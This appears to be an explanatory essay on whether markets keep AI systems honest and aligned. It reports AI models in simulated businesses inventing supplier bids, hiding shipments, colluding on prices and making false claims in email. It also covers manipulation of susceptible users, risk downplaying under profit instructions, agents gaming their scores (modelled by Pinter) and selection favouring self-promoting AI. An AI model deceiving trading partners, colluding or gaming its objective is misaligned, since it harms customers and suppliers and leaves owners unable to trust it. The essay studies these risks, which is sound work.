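Teaching the model about honest persuasion helped at first, but the benefit faded as it learned what won convictions. A penalty for each dishonest strategy worked for longer and cut the use of these strategies by more than half. It also made the models less persuasive. Their effect on the juror rose by only about a quarter, whereas without the penalty the smaller model's rose by three-quarters and the larger model's more than doubled.

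### A year of selling snacks

These models were small and trained for a single task. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, gives the most capable models a task they haven't specifically trained for. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance.

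Andon Labs has reported very different conduct from one model to the next. In May 2026, its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* described an Anthropic model that still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had. The testers found no deception, but the model also earned less. Less than two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* called another Anthropic model a step back towards the earlier deceptive models.

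TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record while making up bids from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reported that these three newer models didn't collude, but all deceived their suppliers.

| | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
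| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices and denied agreed terms |

The models may have treated the instruction to do whatever it takes as permission to bluff, as in a board game. They may also have recognised that no real supplier would lose money. So the results show what these models can do under such an instruction, but not how often they would cheat a real business.

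A version in which several models compete at the same location gives a better idea of how common such conduct is. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in this version. One of the researchers works for Andon Labs. The models were instructed to run a profitable business, and were neither encouraged nor forbidden to deceive or collude.

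Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65% of the misaligned emails involved false claims and 21% involved collusion. In one email, a model suggested that rivals charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and the models that earned more didn't generally have the highest shares.

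Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 218 misaligned emails. They confirmed a dishonest aim in only 33 of these, and in none of the 131 that were misaligned because of a false claim, though the summaries may leave out some intentions. Most false claims were about past payments or deliveries, and the models rarely checked the facts just before writing. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank record that the model could have checked.

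A model was more likely to send a misaligned email when its stock was low or when the recipient had recently sent it such an email. Falling revenue had no detectable link to this behaviour. Bad conduct may therefore spread between AI traders by imitation, although these are correlations and the researchers don't claim causation.

Dishonest selling can also make a market less useful to its buyers. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked AI sellers to rewrite the descriptions of software tools so that AI buyers would select them more often. The sellers weren't told to exaggerate, but many did. With four of the models tested, buyers still found capable tools. In the worst case, buyers chose by position in the list, and the share of tasks they completed fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the result of choosing at random. This is direct evidence for the pressure claim, because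 the descriptions had been a good guide before sellers began competing on them.

Training for profit can improve a market too. The untrained sellers in *Learning to Sell* (2026) tended to accept early offers at low prices. Sellers trained to earn more learned to find out what each buyer would pay, and they more often sold to buyers who valued the product highly, as measured by willingness to pay. But a seller who knows what a buyer would pay can charge close to that amount, which leaves the buyer with little of the gain from the trade.

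### Is AI a special case?

Wells Fargo's staff opened false accounts and Purdue's salespeople misled doctors without using AI. Most of these experiments have no human comparison group, so they can't show that AI sellers lie more than people do. The better arguments for treating AI as a special case are about cost, scale and obedience.

Searching for a persuasive pitch now takes little time or computing power. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single processor. A firm that once needed months of sales to learn which pitch worked can now test thousands on simulated customers in a day. AI can also adapt to each customer. Marcus Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate those who were easily influenced, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved well with the rest. A regulator who tested such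 a model by posing as an ordinary customer would probably find nothing wrong.

A model's faults also affect more people than a salesperson's. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the flattering update. But OpenAI could replace the model within days, whereas Wells Fargo couldn't have retrained its whole sales force so quickly. Developers can also test a model in thousands of conversations before releasing it.

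The argument about obedience is that a dishonest firm has usually needed help from its employees, some of whom object, resign or tell the police. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether AI assistants would raise concerns in their place. Eight models reviewed documents from an invented manufacturer, and each document contained an ambiguous warning sign. In one, accidents had doubled in each of the last two quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold.

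So added a paragraph to some of the instructions, telling the model that its main objective was to maximise profitability. The paragraph also warned against failing to raise serious risks. The share of responses that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and the share that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The models nearly always mentioned the risk, but with the profit instruction they rated it less severe.

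Three of the eight models hardly changed, so obedience of this kind isn't inevitable. Telling models to maximise efficiency or growth produced shifts at least as large as the profit objective did, while telling them to put safety first produced almost none. Human managers might react to the same paragraph in the same way, but So didn't test this. An employee who disagrees can go to a newspaper, though, while an AI assistant generally can't unless its owner allows it.

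Developers can, however, reward or penalise an AI system for things that prices don't reflect, as Wei and colleagues do with their penalty for dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes another example, in which AI merchants have a star rating that affects their sales. The merchants aren't told that inventing a product feature will lower their rating, so they have to learn it from experience. Penalties can only cover the faults that somebody thought to include, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features applies to the rest.

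A richer reward can also have faults. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates markets in which AI firms undercut one another until the market collapses, or a single seller uses many false identities to offer fraudulent goods. Its researchers trained a fairly small model that, by their own combined score, avoided the collapse and detected the fraud better than much larger ones. But an outsider might struggle to tell a firm that has learned not to undercut its rivals from one that has agreed with them to keep prices high.

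Developers can also instruct a model to refuse, but the reward can push the model the other way. El and Zou's models were instructed to stay truthful throughout. OpenAI's outright ban worked better. Its system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election speeches, although it accepted the same training for sales pitches and social media posts.

An AI system can be more honest than market competition would make it, if someone bears the cost of any lost sales. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the honest version persuaded fewer jurors. A seller who used it might lose customers to a rival whose model had no penalty for dishonesty, much as a cereal maker who leaves out the syrup may lose them to one who doesn't. The seller can afford to use the honest model if customers find out who lies, if the law makes lying expensive, or if she has some profit to spare.

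## Would AI weaken the link between markets and human wants?

Customers can punish a dishonest seller only if they have money to spend elsewhere, and most people get most of their money from work. If AI systems did most of the work, people might lose much of their influence over what firms make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power, as long as firms and governments kept replacing people wherever AI did the job better or more cheaply.

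### The argument step by step

The argument covers governments and culture as well as the economy.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work and thought.
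3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards conduct that is bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A rich industry, for example, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift away from what people want, people could eventually lose control of the resources they need to live.

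A cereal maker has to please shoppers to get their money. It also needs workers, who can refuse to do what they think is wrong and who spend their wages on other firms' products. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence that comes from being needed, because nobody has ever seen an economy that didn't need people.

Training language models to win over customers made them somewhat less honest in several of the "Moloch's Bargain" tests, which is some evidence that AI follows bad incentives effectively. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that firms may prefer AI to people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly. If so, replacing people with AI would itself make the economy less responsive to human interests.

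The last step is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress may not be that smooth, because chip factories need stable governments and people who lose their jobs can still vote for a party that promises to slow automation.

It also matters who would gain the power people lost. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these scenarios still depend on AI being misaligned, and presents them as much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. If every AI system did what its owner wanted, some people might lose a great deal of influence, but only to other people.

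### Would anyone still need workers?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than they are at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited. If an hour of computing earns $500 designing medicines but would save a shop only $40 by keeping its accounts, the computer's owner will use it for medicines, and the shop will hire a bookkeeper.

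This works only while computing is scarce. If anybody could build more of it and supply an hour of computing for $5, no bookkeeper could charge more than $5 for the work done in that hour. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that Smith accepts an exception to his argument. If people can turn energy into computing, it could be profitable to let humans starve and use the energy for more AI.

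Mohseni models the relationship as a bargain over resources between people and an AI population with goals of its own. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before AI. If the AI could produce 80% as much without people as with them, it would gain from any deal that left people less than a fifth of the resources, so people could end up better off than before. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up at most a twentieth, which is less than the tenth they need, and they would end up worse off.

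The result depends on how well the AI could manage alone. If it became more productive but still needed people just as much, the threshold would stay the same. People could also keep their position by threatening to cause damage, such as by cutting off electricity. Even an AI that didn't need them at all would leave them a tenth of the resources if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

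In the model, AI systems have goals that differ from their owners'. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the bargain is instead with the people who control it. Most people would then need something to offer its controllers, or a claim on what their machines produce.

### Living on what one owns

Defenders of markets can reply that people don't have to work to be customers. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, has argued that if AI systems and people accepted the same law, people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. Firms would still compete for their money.

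How well this works depends on who owns what. Imagine a village of 100 people with a total income of $100,000 a year. Wages make up $60,000, split equally. The other $40,000 comes from capital, such as shares and land, and ten people receive 90% of it. Then AI doubles total income but replaces every worker, so all income comes from capital. The last column shows what happens if the village taxes this income at 30% and divides the revenue equally.

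| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the ninety villagers with little capital | $644 | $222 | $756 |
| The ninety's share of all income | 58% | 10% | 34% |

Without the tax, every dollar still belongs to a person, so firms still have to satisfy human wants. But they earn 90% of their money by satisfying ten people. If AI had increased total income tenfold, each of the other ninety would have had $1,111, more than before, but together they would still have had 10% of the total. People can therefore become richer while losing influence over what firms produce.

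This worsens an old fault of prices, which already give more weight to the wants of people with more money. It can happen even if no AI misbehaves. Ng's familiar remedy would be to leave prices alone and redistribute income through taxes. If machines did all the work, the tax would not make anyone work less, though it might still discourage investment.

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, among other measures, but they doubt that governments can be relied on to keep such taxes. A state that depends on taxing workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to pay. A state funded by oil can neglect its citizens more safely, and one funded by AI taxes might do the same. Norway is an encouraging exception that saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund owning shares all over the world, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. That is a reason to set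 up such a fund while people's work still gives them bargaining power.

Even the ten owners would need to make sure AI systems used their capital as they wished. Kulveit and colleagues worry that markets could become too fast and complicated for human owners to follow.

### Agents that work for a score

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) whether wages and prices would keep AI agents working for their owners.

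In his model, each firm lets an AI agent divide a fixed amount of computing power between useful work and a task that only raises the agent's score. A software agent, for example, might work on passing tests without writing the program the firm wanted. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score. The owner knows this but can't control the split.

Suppose agents everywhere divert more computing power from useful work to raising their scores. Workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer of them, and wages fall until everybody has a job again. Useful computing power is now scarcer and workers are cheaper, so an extra unit of useful computing power adds more to profit. With Pinter's illustrative figures, halving useful computing power raises this gain by about 74%, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same. The agents care about profit, so they have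 a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline, and part of it comes at workers' expense, through lower wages.

Diversion by one firm's agents can also harm others. Pinter cites the example of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In the model, more diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The disaster reduces profits but does not affect the agents' scores, so agents who expect one give less weight to profit and divert more, which makes the disaster more likely.

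If *a* is the useful share of computing power, *b* the diverted share and *m* the fraction of profit that firms can expect to keep, agents stop diverting more when:

m × 0.2 ÷ a^0.8 = 0.023 ÷ (0.1 + b)

The left side is the expected profit from a little more useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from a little more diversion. The fraction *m* falls as agents divert more. With Pinter's figures, a disaster destroys 99% of income, and there are two stable outcomes.

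| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 99% |

(A third solution, with 35% diverted, is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would lead away from it.) Both columns assume the same technology, but agents expect different amounts of diversion. If they expect little, profit is worth pursuing and they divert little, but if they expect a lot, profit is nearly worthless to them, so they divert a lot. If agents cared roughly 20% more about their scores, only the bad outcome, with high diversion, would remain.

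Pinter chose these figures to show that two stable outcomes are possible, and he doesn't claim that they describe a real economy. The result depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts profits more than scores. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the vicious circle would disappear. Wages and prices also discipline only agents that care at least somewhat about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore them.

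Lacking data, Pinter asked language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for plausible values, and each gave three assessments. Their central estimates all led to a single outcome, with 1% to 7% of computing power diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a disaster in a year. This is weak reassurance, because the low diversion came mostly from the models' own estimates of how often AI agents misbehave, and the calculation added little to them. Two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed implied a 68% and an 83% chance of disaster.

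Pinter's model also separates two worries that Kulveit and colleagues connect. In his calculation, AI takes over more tasks and the share that still needs people falls from 65% to 55%. If the amount of computing power stays the same, output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%, but diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% because useful work becomes more profitable and agents do more of it. An economy could therefore need people less and still have less diversion by AI, although workers would be poorer. If firms responded by installing more computing power, diversion could rise again.

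Firms in the basic model invest too much in AI because each ignores how its investment adds to the shared risk and bids up wages, which weakens the discipline on everyone's agents. People would be better off if all firms invested slightly less. With two industries, a cut may not help. If makers of electronic devices install more AI, they produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, and its higher price can draw software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a small tax on AI helps in one industry but does harm in the other. An official would have to know which industry to tax, and Hayek would have doubted that any official could. In the one-industry model, a safer policy is to move some money from extra computing power to checking what agents do, because this reduces the risk without reducing useful output.

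### Which AI systems would spread?

Pinter assumes that what agents care about never changes. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would change it. Natural selection needs only individuals that vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies, and AI systems could meet these conditions without wanting to reproduce. Suppose 1% of AI systems spend some effort getting people to run more copies of them, and so leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. After about 48 generations, they would make up half of all systems.

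Selection doesn't always favour selfishness, since breeders have used it to produce docile dogs and cattle. *The Selfish Machine* argues that foresighted people could select AI systems for obedience in the same way, even in a ruthless market. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous. Its disagreement with him is therefore about how long and how well people will do the selecting.

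Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-seeking firms that use AI to produce goods and also to produce and promote more AI. A machine that steers production towards making more machines can then displace one that produces efficiently for consumers. If buyers could see exactly what each machine does, they could avoid the self-promoting ones. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports their result that, when machines aren't fully transparent, the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to "catastrophic levels".

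In *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), agents act like farmers who plant, trade and expand. An agent can't use what it sends to people to expand, so generous agents grow more slowly. Chassang asks whether rules about sharing and trading could keep generous agents from dying out. As an invented example, suppose agents that share trade only with one another. An agent grows by 10% a season if it can trade and 6% if it can't, and sharing lowers its growth by 3 percentage points. A rare selfish agent with nobody to trade with grows by 6%, while those that share grow by 7%. But once there are enough selfish agents to trade among themselves, they grow by 10% and take over.

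Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, are more hopeful, at least about the period when AI still depends on people. They point out that copies of the same AI system share software and hardware, so they can all fail at once and may need people to restore them. If people restore the copies that have been helpful, helping people insures a copy against such failures.

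Suppose, using invented figures, that a shared failure happens in one generation out of five. In a normal generation, a copy that works only for itself leaves 2 copies, and a copy that helps people leaves 1.5. In a failure, the selfish copy leaves 0.2 on average, because people restore few of them, and the helpful copy leaves 1.

| Share of copies that help people | Copies left in a normal generation | Copies left in a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
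|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 26% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.68 | 42% |
| All | 1.5 | 1.0 | 38% |

Suppose a line of AI systems grows fastest when 60% of its copies help people. Lines with that mix would come to dominate. But if selfish copies learn to recover from failures by themselves, this can change. Once each leaves an average of 0.5 copies after a failure, the line grows fastest when none of its copies help people, even though helpful copies still survive failures twice as well.

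The insurance also fails if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or stop checking. Checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the helpful AI it produces, so each person would rather leave the checking to others. Strict penalties don't necessarily solve this, because if inspectors make mistakes, penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. Even if selection favours some help, it may be less than people need to survive. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, though, AI that can't recover without people can't drive the human population to zero, because it declines when they do.

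Mohseni's bargaining model leads to a similar condition. When AI systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only if misaligned systems are reliably penalised, for example because developers retire them or customers leave. In all of these models, alignment therefore depends on somebody who can see what an AI system is doing and has the power to act on it. Customers have had that power because they have money, but for many people it would shrink if their wages fell.

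### Two decisions by AI developers

For now, developers decide which systems spread, and the models do not establish how careful competition allows developers to be. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Shleifer's account of how competition makes scruples expensive would predict this, since a company loses most by pausing when its rivals are close behind.

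In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it. OpenAI's decision is harder to explain with the same account.

Anthropic dropped a promise about its future conduct, while OpenAI withheld an actual product, at least for a time, so the two decisions aren't opposites. OpenAI may also have been protecting its profits, since business customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits and new laws. The shelved release shows that a developer under heavy competition can still hold back a faulty model. It is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that customers liked but that harmed other people.

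### Let markets steer AI, or change the economy first?

Some technologists think governments should interfere with this competition as little as possible. The American investor Marc Andreessen made the case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), citing Hayek's argument that no central authority can know enough to run an economy. He also argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticise a related movement, effective accelerationism, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They say it holds that everything good comes from growth, that human wants are infinite, and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society.

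Critics usually give too little weight to the point about delay. If AI would help to find a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, then 100,000 more people would die because of a year's pause, and nobody would be able to identify them. Hayek's argument also applies well to many decisions about AI. For example, a government office would struggle to decide how much computing power should go to hospitals, farms and film studios.

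But Hayek's argument relies on people knowing what they need and being able to bid for it. Prices would carry much less information about the ninety villagers' needs after they lost their wages to AI. And no price includes the shared risk in Pinter's model, so firms that followed prices perfectly would still take too much of it. An accelerationist could accept a tax or strict liability for that risk and leave the rest to markets, but would then have to give up the idea that AI should develop without constraint.

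O'Neill and colleagues, sustainability researchers in Barcelona and elsewhere, argue that people can't align AI with human values without first aligning the economy, which they think pursues endless growth at the expense of well-being and the environment. They call this the economic alignment problem. They think efficiency alone won't solve it, because people who save resources usually produce and consume more. They propose capping resource use, and they prefer AI systems that work as tools to ones that act on their own. They also want firms and governments to aim for enough of what people need instead of as much as possible.

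Aiming for enough rather than as much as possible would limit the damage from a bad proxy, since the worst results in models of proxy optimisation came from searching too hard. But a firm that stops early may lose to one that doesn't, so O'Neill and colleagues want rules that apply to everyone.

O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing when they say that developing very capable AI in a growing economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models on ratings, tests and sales. This can produce a model that flatters its users, but that isn't the same as training it to increase GDP. Changing the economy first also poses a timing problem, because governments have argued about growth and the environment for half a century, and O'Neill and colleagues expect AI to change far faster than that. Governments could tax AI revenue or cap data centres' electricity use without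 waiting for a new economic system.

### Paying for benefit

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to change what firms earn money for. They describe how a social media user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement in the ranking system, then a number of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Each step loses part of what the user wanted, so an AI system that served the company perfectly would still serve the user badly.

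They blame this partly on the habit of recording only what people choose. A record of someone scrolling looks the same whether the person does it out of friendship, boredom or addiction. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which would also record why something matters to a person and how it fits with the person's other values. They say these models are still mostly theoretical.

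One proposed use of AI is an intermediary that buys things on people's behalf and earns more the more they benefit. Suppose a million people each pay an intermediary $10 a month. It bargains with social media companies for all of them, and pays a company more if users say six months later that the company's product brought them closer to their friends. A company would then lose money by keeping people scrolling when it doesn't benefit them. An intermediary that acted for every student on a campus could get them out of a product market trap by arranging for all of them to leave TikTok at once.

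Benefit would become a new proxy, however, once money depended on it. The American government once rewarded job-training agencies for how many trainees had work when they left the programme. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in 2004 that agencies timed the official leaving dates to improve their figures, and that this made the training less effective. An intermediary could similarly prefer clients who are easy to please. If it talked to them every day, it could also persuade them that it had helped, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o won approval from its users.

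Thick models of value might make such tricks easier to spot, because a client who wanted closer friendships could check whether she was seeing her friends more. But somebody has to decide which of her wants count as values and which as addictions. Edelman and colleagues hope to do this without imposing a single idea of a good life. The intermediary has a financial interest in the answer, and if the client decides for herself, she may repeat whatever the intermediary encouraged in their last conversation.

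The new proxy could still be much better than the old one. A user's honest answer after six months is a better measure of her good than the minutes she spent on an app. The proxy's quality would depend partly on whether an independent body asks the questions and whether clients can easily switch intermediaries.

An intermediary would also work only for people who could pay it. In the village, the ten owners could afford excellent ones, while the other ninety would have to pay the $120 a year from an income of $222.
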